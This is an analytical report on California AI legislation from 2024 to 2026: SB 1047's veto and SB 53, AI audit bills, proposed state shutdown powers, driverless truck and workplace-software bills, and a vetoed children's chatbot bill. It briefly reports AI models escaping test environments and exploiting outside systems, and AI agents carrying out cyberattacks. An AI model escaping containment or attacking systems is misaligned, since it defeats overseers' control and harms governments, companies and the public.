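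Supporters did not believe the first objection. Alexander wrote that nobody had asked for rules on small models. Opponents had worried that the bill would burden small companies, and supporters had readily guaranteed that it wouldn't. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" a few weeks earlier, and argued that he would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Mowshowitz also quoted Michael Cohen, who noted that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough.

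One of Alexander's sources suggested, more charitably, that Newsom wanted to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying models. A company that adapted a general model for legal work, for example, would be responsible for the adapted model's safety. This interpretation fits Newsom's second objection better than his first. Alexander replied that this approach would do little about the dangers SB 1047 targeted, since a terrorist group that adapted a model to plan attacks would be unlikely to follow California's rules on its use.

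### How the bill came back

On the day of the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on safeguards for AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Newsom also signed SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its work on AI threats to infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024). Alexander doubted that the group would achieve anything. Li had written an article against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

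The group published a draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft asked legislators to consider making companies disclose risks, having independent parties evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers and creating a way to report harmful models to the government. Newsom welcomed the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in a statement on 17 June (Governor of California, 2025). Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) reported that the final version still favoured whistleblower protections and independent audits. But the experts did not endorse a particular bill, and they left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

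Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the report came out, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. Two of the three organisations behind SB 1047 had returned, one through its Californian affiliate.

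The committee approved SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, but Wiener then amended it again to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The July version had protected contractors who reported dangers and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but neither provision survived. The bill also lost a requirement for annual independent audits during its passage. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

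### What changed between the two bills

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the law he signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developers must write one before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
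| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
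| Whistleblowers | Protection includes contractors' staff | Protection for developers' employees only |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who might train a covered model | No requirement |
| Updating the rules | A state agency, with the approval of a new board | The Department of Technology advises the legislature every year |
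| CalCompute | A group to plan it | A group to plan it |

SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish how it will handle catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't do what it promised. But if a company publishes a weak plan and follows it, the state cannot use SB 53 to stop it from releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have allowed the state to sue because the model was dangerous.

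The 2025 law does more than shorten SB 1047. It allows both companies and the public to report possible safety incidents (Governor of California, 2025). Developers must also send the state assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, although the text published by the California Legislature exempts these assessments from public records requests. Covering internal use matters because a company may use a model in its own research long before selling it. The law omits the parts of SB 1047 that could have stopped a release or put an independent auditor inside a company.

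SB 53 also helps test the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold as the earlier bill, puts its main duties on large companies, and takes no more account of how people use a model. Newsom signed it anyway, so he evidently didn't require a bill to cover smaller models. The critics were right about that, but it doesn't follow that lobbying decided the veto. He may have thought the duties in SB 1047 were too heavy and preferred to criticise the bill in words that wouldn't make him sound opposed to safety.

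### Three opinions about the veto

Supporters disagreed about why the bill had failed. Alexander blamed its opponents' political influence. He wrote that they had been "optimizing for political clout for decades", while the AI safety movement was much younger and its members cared about too many other things to get involved in gubernatorial recall elections. His main example was Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander admitted that he didn't fully understand Conway's motives, and he had no direct evidence that Conway changed Newsom's mind.

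A year later, the safety groups still lacked decades of influence, but they got a law from the same governor. The kind of influence Alexander described was therefore not enough to block regulation entirely, though it may have limited what the law contained. The late amendments to SB 53 all reduced what the state could demand, and opponents had less reason to defeat a bill that no longer contained the clauses they most disliked.

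Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, advised its supporters to break it into smaller parts. In a passage Alexander quoted, he suggested treating audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements as separate issues, and predicted that serious work on any of them would lead to something sensible. His advice held up fairly well. SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and computing and passed as a transparency law. Audits went into other bills, but they were the hardest part to pass even on their own. It is unclear whether a stricter SB 53 would have been vetoed too.

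Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about catastrophic risk should support a single large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball feared that such an alliance would turn the safety movement into a general movement against AI. Alexander was more open to it, partly because the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* had covered SB 1047 sympathetically. He thought the fight over the bill had shown the left that people worried about AI risk were willing to oppose large technology companies.

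No such bill appeared, so the idea was never properly tested. Wiener's next bill was narrower. Safety groups took up audits again in 2026, but the registered supporters of one of their main bills included children's and privacy organisations and no unions. SB 1047 failed despite support from an actors' union, though actors had less at stake in a bill about catastrophes than in one about copying their voices. Union support also does not guarantee Newsom's signature, as he had vetoed the farmworkers' heat illness bill twice.

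### What happened to the audits

SB 53 was one of at least four bills that lost an audit requirement in the 2025–26 session. Two others concerned companion chatbots, and one concerned AI in health care, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The bills had different authors and dealt with different risks, so SB 53 is unlikely to have lost its audit requirement for reasons specific to that bill. The committee reported that, as of July 2026, California had never enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

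The committee found a possible reason in a letter from four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association. They argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed, with no agreed procedures, no certification of competence and too few people to examine complex systems. Financial auditors, by comparison, can lose their licence for misconduct. The committee's analysts concluded that the state would have to decide who could audit AI systems, and by what standards, before it could require audits.

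Two bills attempted this in 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 created a commission to write standards for auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 created a state register of auditors and rules on their independence. The two legislators designed the bills to work together, and SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, which the Senate passed 31 to 7 before the Assembly committee considered it on 1 July.

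Under the July version of SB 813, a seven-member commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether a system complied with California law, and an advanced one would test whether it was substantially safer than the law required. Auditors with enough expertise to apply the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations". A company that failed to meet a standard would not be liable for that reason alone. If someone sued a company over harm from an AI system, the court could consider that an auditor had examined the system, but this would not settle the case.

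Newsom signed both bills in September 2026. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor, though companies may want an audit to reassure customers or to help defend themselves in court. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026. Its supporters have instead obtained the institutions that a mandatory system would need, but the commission is not due to exist until July 2027.

SB 813 is better described as a partial recovery of a dropped SB 1047 provision than as that bill's successor, since it shares only one of SB 1047's subjects and makes voluntary what SB 1047 required. It also did not return from defeat, because McNerney had introduced it in 2025 and the same two-year session was still running.

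The business groups had complained that auditing had no standards, yet TechNet opposed SB 813, and the Chamber opposed it unless the author made changes. This makes it harder to know how seriously to take their earlier complaint. The Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about AI in fields as different as medicine and cybersecurity, and wanted to leave the work to established standards bodies. TechNet warned of conflicting rules, as Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes. These concerns are reasonable, but they also suggest that creating a profession of auditors would not by itself end the opposition to compulsory audits.

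The most advanced developers had become more favourable to outside testing and audits than their trade associations. In 2024 Anthropic wanted government and industry to develop third-party testing gradually, because it wasn't clear what a good test would be. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests and audits, with a power to block models that failed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, joined Anthropic in publicly supporting an Illinois bill that included yearly audits. But neither company was a registered supporter of California's SB 813 in July.

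### The proposals of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and private companies, Newsom convened a new panel of experts and ordered state agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. On 18 November he released recommendations by the Government Operations Agency, which had consulted the panel. The agency recommended compulsory safety standards and continuous independent oversight of developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human involvement.

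These recommendations would restore several parts of SB 1047 in a stronger form. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, and the recommendations would also let the state order a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once it had passed.

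Auditors would need a licence, and the state could revoke it if they lacked independence or expertise. The recommendations also include a suggestion that legislators consider having officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as is usual, the auditor has a reason not to offend it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies.

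Some smaller losses from 2025 would also be reversed. Contractors would regain whistleblower protection, and developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, rather than the current 15 days, a shorter deadline than SB 1047 set. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for the CalCompute computing cluster. The state's plan for the cluster is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

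Newsom's press release describes baseline standards that "all AI companies" would have to follow, but UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that the standards would apply to major developers of advanced models. If so, Newsom is still not proposing to cover small models, even though he gave their omission as a reason for vetoing SB 1047.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. He was more cautious during the campaign; CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to guidelines Newsom had just announced. After the election, Becerra said developers "do not get to grade their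 own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), which drew on material from Newsom's office. Becerra called the panel's work a starting point, so he has not promised to accept all of it.

AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also asked Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. Regulation could also come through the ballot. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed initiative that would create an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies. As of December 2026, however, SB 53 remains California's main law on catastrophic AI risk, and compulsory audits and emergency shutdowns are only recommendations.

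### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The simplest explanation for the different results in 2024 and 2025 is that Wiener conceded a great deal. The governor and author were the same, and two of the three sponsors returned, but SB 53's duties were much cheaper to meet than SB 1047's. It is harder to say how many of the concessions were necessary, because Wiener never sent Newsom a version between the two. In veto bargaining models, a governor might reject the first offer even if he would have accepted a stronger bill than the one he later signs.

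The expert group probably helped as well. Newsom could present SB 53 as the result of his own experts' advice and sign it without admitting he had been wrong about SB 1047. But the group also recommended independent evaluation, which the law lacks. Opponents' objections seem to have outweighed the experts' advice on that point.

Legislative momentum best explains why the bill returned so quickly. Wiener already knew the subject from writing the first bill, and he had a coalition and tested text on whistleblowers and CalCompute. Newsom's veto added to the momentum because he promised further action and appointed people to work on it. The failed attempt made it easier to bring back a bill, but the 2025 version left out the audit and shutdown clauses, and there is little sign that the earlier attempt had made the strictest provisions more acceptable.

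OpenAI's and Anthropic's later support for compulsory audits may be partly a delayed effect of SB 1047. Two years of debate could have made audits seem normal and given the companies time to prepare for them. Their models had also become much more capable. Amodei wrote that risks he had once discussed in the abstract were now "clearly here", which suggests that changes in the technology at least partly explain the support.

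The cyberattacks of 2026 are a plausible reason for Newsom's shift that autumn from voluntary audits to compulsory ones and state shutdown orders. In his press release, he cited dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The attacks cannot explain SB 53, which was already law, and they don't explain the origin of SB 813 either. The Senate had passed SB 813 by the start of July, and the committee mentioned no attack by an AI agent in its long case for audits that month.

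Newsom also had political reasons to take a tougher position. CalMatters reports that he is widely expected to run for president, and he contrasted his plan with President Trump's reliance on the companies to regulate themselves. He will leave office in January, so he can recommend strict rules without having to decide whether to sign them. Becerra will face the choice Newsom faced in 2024, and many of the same business groups will probably oppose compulsory audits.

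## Two union bills in California, on driverless trucks and on firing by software

SB 1047's supporters got a law from Newsom on their second try by giving up the bill's strictest parts. California's unions had mixed results with him. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, backed bills to keep a human on board heavy driverless trucks. Newsom vetoed two of them, and the state now allows such trucks to run without a driver. The state's union federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying on software alone to fire people. Newsom vetoed it too, but signed a narrower version a year later. The Teamsters supported both campaigns, so which union was involved doesn't fully explain the different results.

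### Two vetoes on driverless trucks

Assemblymembers Cecilia Aguiar-Curry and Laura Friedman wrote the first truck bill, AB 316, in 2023. According to La's *Regulate driverless trucks*, it would have required a "human safety operator" inside any running autonomous vehicle that weighed 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Manufacturers would also have had to report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the operator requirement would last at least five years, though supporters said lawmakers could lift it sooner if they were confident the trucks were safe.

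The Assembly passed AB 316 by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2023). Newsom's business development office had already written to Aguiar-Curry that the bill would make California less competitive and undermine existing oversight, so legislators had good reason to expect his September veto.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that existing rules were sufficient and that the bill was "not needed at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*. Driverless technology companies and chambers of commerce had opposed the bill, while the Teamsters and highway safety advocates had supported it. Much of the dispute was about who should decide when the trucks were safe. The legislature had given the DMV that power, but Friedman said the department had "not done a great job". San Francisco's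 fire chief had complained that driverless taxis were getting in the way of emergency crews. Newsom, who had appointed the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, said he had "great confidence" in him.

Aguiar-Curry returned in 2024 with AB 2286, which the Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) calls "nearly identical" to the bill Newsom had rejected the year before. The Senate passed it 31 to 3 and the Assembly 70 to 1, Land Line reported. Newsom vetoed it on 27 September, two days before he vetoed SB 1047. This time he could also cite draft DMV rules for heavy trucks, which were open for public comment until mid-October. He noted that California was the only state actively prohibiting these vehicles, according to Safety+Health's *California governor again vetoes bill banning large driverless trucks*.

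Aguiar-Curry said AB 2286's requirement for a safety operator would not stop companies from testing or deploying autonomous trucks anywhere in the state. Opponents called the bill a permanent ban, according to Overdrive's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban*. That was an exaggeration, but the requirement had no firm end date. It would have lasted until the state had evaluated the technology. According to the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), the DMV's report for that evaluation was due in 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever was later, and only if the legislature funded it.

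Newsom also wrote that his office had offered "multiple rounds of suggested amendments", which the bill's supporters did not accept. If so, they had a chance to get a weaker bill signed and chose to send him the old one. The union lost little immediately by refusing, because the DMV still prohibited heavy trucks from running without a driver. Another veto would leave that prohibition in place, at least until the department finished its new rules.

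### The third attempt and the Teamsters' money

In 2025 Aguiar-Curry offered a narrower bill, AB 33, which would have prohibited driverless trucks only from delivering commercial goods directly to a home or business. She told CalMatters she hoped the changes might appeal to Newsom. How much she had conceded would depend on what counted as a delivery to a business, since most freight eventually goes to one. By June the Assembly had passed the bill, with only a handful of Republicans voting no.

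AB 33 apparently never became law. The Teamsters went to court in August 2026 to challenge the DMV's rules on driverless trucks, and press reports on the case mentioned no state law restricting deliveries. The legislative session ended that month, and any bill that had not passed by then died. It is unclear where AB 33 stopped, so its failure is weaker evidence of Newsom's views than the two earlier vetoes.

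CalMatters found that the Teamsters gave at least $2.7 million to California legislators' campaigns between 2015 and mid-2025. Aguiar-Curry received at least $15,950 of that from the union and its affiliates, less than 1% of the total. She denied that the money had influenced her decision to try again, saying "I'm not here to serve the lobbyists", and argued that the bill would protect public safety and jobs. The donations may have helped the bills in the legislature, but the governor was the obstacle in 2023 and 2024.

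Peter Finn, a regional vice president of the Teamsters, defended the union's promise to keep bringing the bill back by telling CalMatters that "the only person that's wrong on this issue is the governor". His view was understandable after two nearly unanimous votes in the legislature, though members may have voted yes partly because they expected a veto. The union's persistence also fits the reintroduction rule, since the union expects to lose many jobs to driverless trucks.

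### The state's rules and the union's lawsuit

In April 2026 the DMV lifted its ban on driverless heavy trucks. Companies must test their trucks with a safety driver and complete 500,000 miles at each stage of certification, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*. The 2024 draft of the rules would have limited heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and barred them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials.

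The new rules put the union in a worse position. Until April, heavy trucks needed a human on board even if no new law passed, but companies will now eventually be able to run them without one. To restore the requirement, the Teamsters need a change in the law, a court ruling or new rules, while the industry only needs to prevent such a change.

*Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the union sued several state agencies on 5 August. The union's main argument is procedural. California agencies must do a detailed economic study of any rule whose costs or benefits to the state exceed $50 million in a year. The union's lawyer, Julie Dickinson, says the truck rules will have an effect of more than $280 million in their first year and that the DMV did no such study. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco,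 rejected the claim that the department had rushed, saying it had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions.

Both could be right, because a long process can still omit a required study. But the union has asked the court to rescind the rules only until the DMV completes the study and consults the public. A union victory would delay driverless trucks, but the DMV could then adopt much the same rules again.

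The union's estimate of the jobs at risk should be treated with some caution. The union says the rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). That figure can't count only the state's freight drivers, because the Los Angeles Times puts their number at more than 130,000. It may include other kinds of driving and related work.

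### What the unions can expect from Becerra

The Teamsters may have a better chance once Becerra takes office. He belonged to the Laborers' union as a student and has a record of supporting unions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Early endorsements leave labor in unusual position at start of Becerra era*. A change of governor has helped unions before. Teachers' unions endorsed Newsom early in the 2018 campaign, and one of his first acts in office was to champion charter school transparency rules that they had failed for years to get passed.

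Becerra owes most unions much less than Newsom did. The Laborers were the only union to support him from the start. The California Federation of Labor endorsed four other candidates in March 2026, and the service workers' union SEIU split its endorsement between Becerra and Tom Steyer. Most unions joined him only after he had won the June primary, when he no longer needed their help to beat his Republican opponent.

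Business groups did more to help Becerra. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business interests put $37 million into a committee against Steyer, which helped him, and the Chamber endorsed Becerra shortly after the primary. Meta and Airbnb donated to a committee supporting him. Dan Schnur told the Los Angeles Times that Becerra could be much more independent than Democratic governors normally are. That could mean signing a truck bill despite industry opposition, or leaving Newsom's rules alone despite union pressure.

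Becerra might not need a bill to help the Teamsters. The governor appoints the DMV's director, so he could choose someone willing to rewrite the rules. He could also direct the state to settle the lawsuit and carry out the economic study. Either approach would spare him a public fight over a statute, but a later governor could undo a rule more easily than a law.

### The first bill on firing by software

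Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in December 2024. It covered automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment about people. A warehouse might use one to rank workers by speed, or a delivery company to decide which drivers to drop.

The union federation sponsored SB 7. Other supporters included the Teamsters, the nurses' union, the state Democratic Party and the Center for Democracy & Technology, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7*. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Uber, hospitals and county governments, which had an interest because the bill would also have applied to public employers.

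Before the final votes, McNerney accepted Assembly amendments that removed duties on the companies that sell the software, leaving only employers to comply. The amendments also removed workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct wrong data and sue an employer themselves. The floor analysis still lists employers' complaints about the rights to correct data and to sue, though the final bill included neither.

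Even after the concessions, SB 7 passed the Assembly in September 2025 with 45 votes, only four more than it needed. Seventeen members voted against it and 18 did not vote. The Senate approved the final version 28 to 9.

Newsom vetoed it in October. He wrote that the bill would have required employers to notify workers about "even the most innocuous tools" instead of targeting actual misuse. He also objected to a clause preventing employers from using customer ratings as the main input to a decision, because ratings could help a company reward good workers. He wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency worked before signing a new law. He agreed with McNerney that software could harm workers in some cases, particularly when employers used it to discipline or fire them.

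The message gave a fairly clear outline of a bill he might sign. A narrower version could drop the general notices and the limits on ratings, and focus on discipline and firing.

### The second version

McNerney introduced that bill, SB 947, on 2 February 2026, about four months after the veto, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). His office called it a "reboot" of SB 7 with changes to address the governor's concerns. The union federation sponsored this bill too. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 on 30 August, the Senate agreed to the final text 28 to 10 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 30 September.

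The table compares the vetoed text, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), with the signed law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a system starts making or assisting decisions on pay, schedules, promotion and other matters | None |
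| Job applicants | Employer must say if it uses software in hiring | No requirement |
| List of systems | Employer must keep one | No requirement |
| Customer ratings | Cannot be the only or main input | No such limit |
| Discipline and firing | Cannot rely on software alone | Same |
| Human review | If software is the main basis, a person reviews its output and gathers other relevant information, if any | If software is the main basis, a person must corroborate the decision, or the employer cannot use the output |
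| Notice afterwards | Employer says it used software and whom to contact | Same, and confirms that a person corroborated the output |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data, once a year | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Employer must show that it complied or did not rely mainly on software |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
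| Federal work | Employers may still meet federal contract requirements | Exempts uses needed for federally regulated aircraft, defence and space work |
| Start | Notices about existing systems due by April 2026 | July 2027 |

McNerney fully met Newsom's first two objections by removing the advance notices and the rule on customer ratings. He did not meet the third. The law leaves the privacy agency's rules in force alongside its own, as SB 7 would have, though its later start gives the state some time to observe them. But Newsom signed it less than a year after describing those rules as still to come. The state couldn't have learned much about how they worked by then, so this objection probably mattered less to him than the others.

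Independent contractors lost the most. SB 7 covered "deactivation", when a company such as Uber closes a driver's account, which can amount to firing the driver. Employers had asked McNerney to exclude contractors, though Newsom had not done so in his veto message. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that McNerney removed deactivation from the main provisions and replaced "worker" with "employee" late in the bill's passage.

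Yet the law is stricter than SB 7 about the decisions it still covers. Under the vetoed bill, a manager could have reviewed a score, found no other relevant information and fired the worker anyway. Under SB 947, the employer cannot use a score that nobody can corroborate, or one that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The burden of proof is also new, and the penalty now clearly applies to each violation. Newsom appears to have been more concerned about how many workers and routine decisions the bill affected than about how strictly it regulated firing.

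The stricter review still has weaknesses. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says the human reviewer must provide separate evidence, but the law also lets the reviewer rely on the data behind the software's output. If software marks a warehouse worker as slow, for example, a manager could confirm this from the same scanning records. The burden-of-proof clause also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It applies once someone has shown that an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but doesn't mention termination, so employers may argue that it doesn't cover some of the firings McNerney wrote the bill to address.

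Some provisions failed twice. The Assembly had removed workers' right to sue from SB 7, and McNerney included it in an early version of SB 947 but later dropped it. His office also advertised a ban on using software to predict workers' behaviour, but the signed law forbids such predictions only when an employer uses them against someone for exercising a legal right. The previous year's debate had not made either provision easier to pass, just as SB 1047 had not made compulsory audits easier in 2025.

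### What employers still opposed

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947 and complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The Chamber had a point about the definitions. The law defines an automated decision system exactly as SB 7 did, so it still covers software that merely assists a manager. The most demanding duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on the software, but the law doesn't define "primarily". A manager who considers a score alongside two other reports may not know whether her decision meets that test.

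Newsom signed other laws on AI at work the same day. AB 1883 forbids employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety, and SB 951 requires them to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). He also approved limits on AI in patient care, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026).

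As that headline suggests, the unions did not get everything. Mondaq lists three AI and privacy bills that Newsom vetoed that season: AB 1542, SB 903 and AB 2575. SB 903 would have restricted AI in psychotherapy, and Newsom objected that its definitions were imprecise and that it could hinder therapists. AB 1542 would have stopped businesses from selling sensitive personal information even with the person's consent. It is unclear which of the three bills unions backed, but his complaints about breadth and practicality resemble those he made about SB 7.

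### Why only one campaign produced a law

Anyone judging by the votes would have expected the opposite result. Only one Assembly member voted against AB 2286, which failed, while the bill on firing never reached two thirds of the Assembly. Legislative momentum doesn't explain the result either, because both campaigns, including the Teamsters', had plenty of it by 2025, and it helped both return quickly.

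Concessions explain the results better. Aguiar-Curry sent Newsom nearly the same bill twice, and he gave nearly the same answer both times. McNerney removed most of what Newsom had criticised, and Newsom signed the second version. AB 33 complicates this explanation because it was narrower than the earlier truck bills and apparently still failed.

One reason may be that the truck dispute had less room for compromise. Companies buy driverless trucks largely to avoid paying drivers, and a law requiring a human on board removes most of that benefit. Aguiar-Curry could make the rule cover fewer trips or years, but companies would still lose most of the benefit on each trip it covered. But an employer that must have a manager check a dismissal can still use software to schedule shifts and measure performance. McNerney could therefore make his bill much cheaper for employers while keeping a protection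 that unions valued.

The regulators also mattered, though Newsom cited one in each dispute. The DMV was preparing to allow what the Teamsters wanted to forbid, so signing their bill would have meant overruling his own appointee. The privacy agency's rules only partly overlapped with SB 7, and employers could comply with both. In 2026 he no longer had to choose between the agency and the unions.

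It is harder to say which campaign faced the stronger industry. SB 7 had far more registered opponents, but most employers would lose only a little under the narrower bill. A few truck developers had their whole business at stake, which by Olson's reasoning gave each a strong incentive to fight. They could also present themselves as a new industry that California might lose to other states. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation, said of Newsom that "his favorite word is 'innovation'" (Los Angeles Times, *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). The innovation argument had less force against SB 947, which regulated employers that use software, not the companies that make it.

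Public opinion does little to explain the difference. The truck bill's supporters cited polls showing that Californians were wary of fully autonomous trucks, but these did not persuade Newsom. Timing may have helped the firing bill. Newsom signed it the day after President Trump and technology executives agreed that their companies would largely police themselves, and he told reporters that California had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. He vetoed the truck bills in 2023 and 2024, when he had less to gain politically from appearing tough on AI. The DMV's decision in April 2026 suggests that he had not changed his mind about trucks by then, but there is no sign that a truck bill reached him that September.

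## A vetoed bill on children's chatbots and the threat of a ballot measure

On 13 October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from anyone under 18. The bill came from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. Supporters of the first bill on firing by software, which Newsom vetoed the same month, went back to the legislature, but Common Sense Media threatened to put a measure on the ballot instead. Eleven months after the veto, Newsom signed SB 1119, which regulates the same products in much more detail.

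### What AB 1064 would have banned

A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates a lasting, humanlike relationship with its user. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced AB 1064, defined the term broadly enough to include general products such as ChatGPT, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, had sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him.

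Under the bill, a company could offer a companion chatbot to a child only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. These included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety. The test depended on what the chatbot might do, regardless of how hard the company had tried to prevent it.

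Bauer-Kahan had already made concessions in amendments on 5 September, which removed whistleblower protections, limits on training AI with children's data, and coverage of other AI products, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill 31 to 6 and the Assembly 60 to 8, both majorities of more than two thirds.

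The trade association CCIA led the opposition. It argued that no general-purpose model could pass the test, since a chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager without knowing that she had an eating disorder. Companies would therefore shut out minors, it said. OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. An advocacy group estimated that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months fighting California's chatbot measures, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

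Newsom's veto message followed CCIA's argument closely. He wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. His worry about a ban was reasonable, because a language model's replies vary and no developer can rule out every harmful one. However, a court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

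At the same time, Newsom signed a weaker bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called it "basically a Nothing Burger". But Newsom promised in his veto message to work with legislators on a further bill in 2026, building on SB 243.

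### How a ballot measure creates pressure

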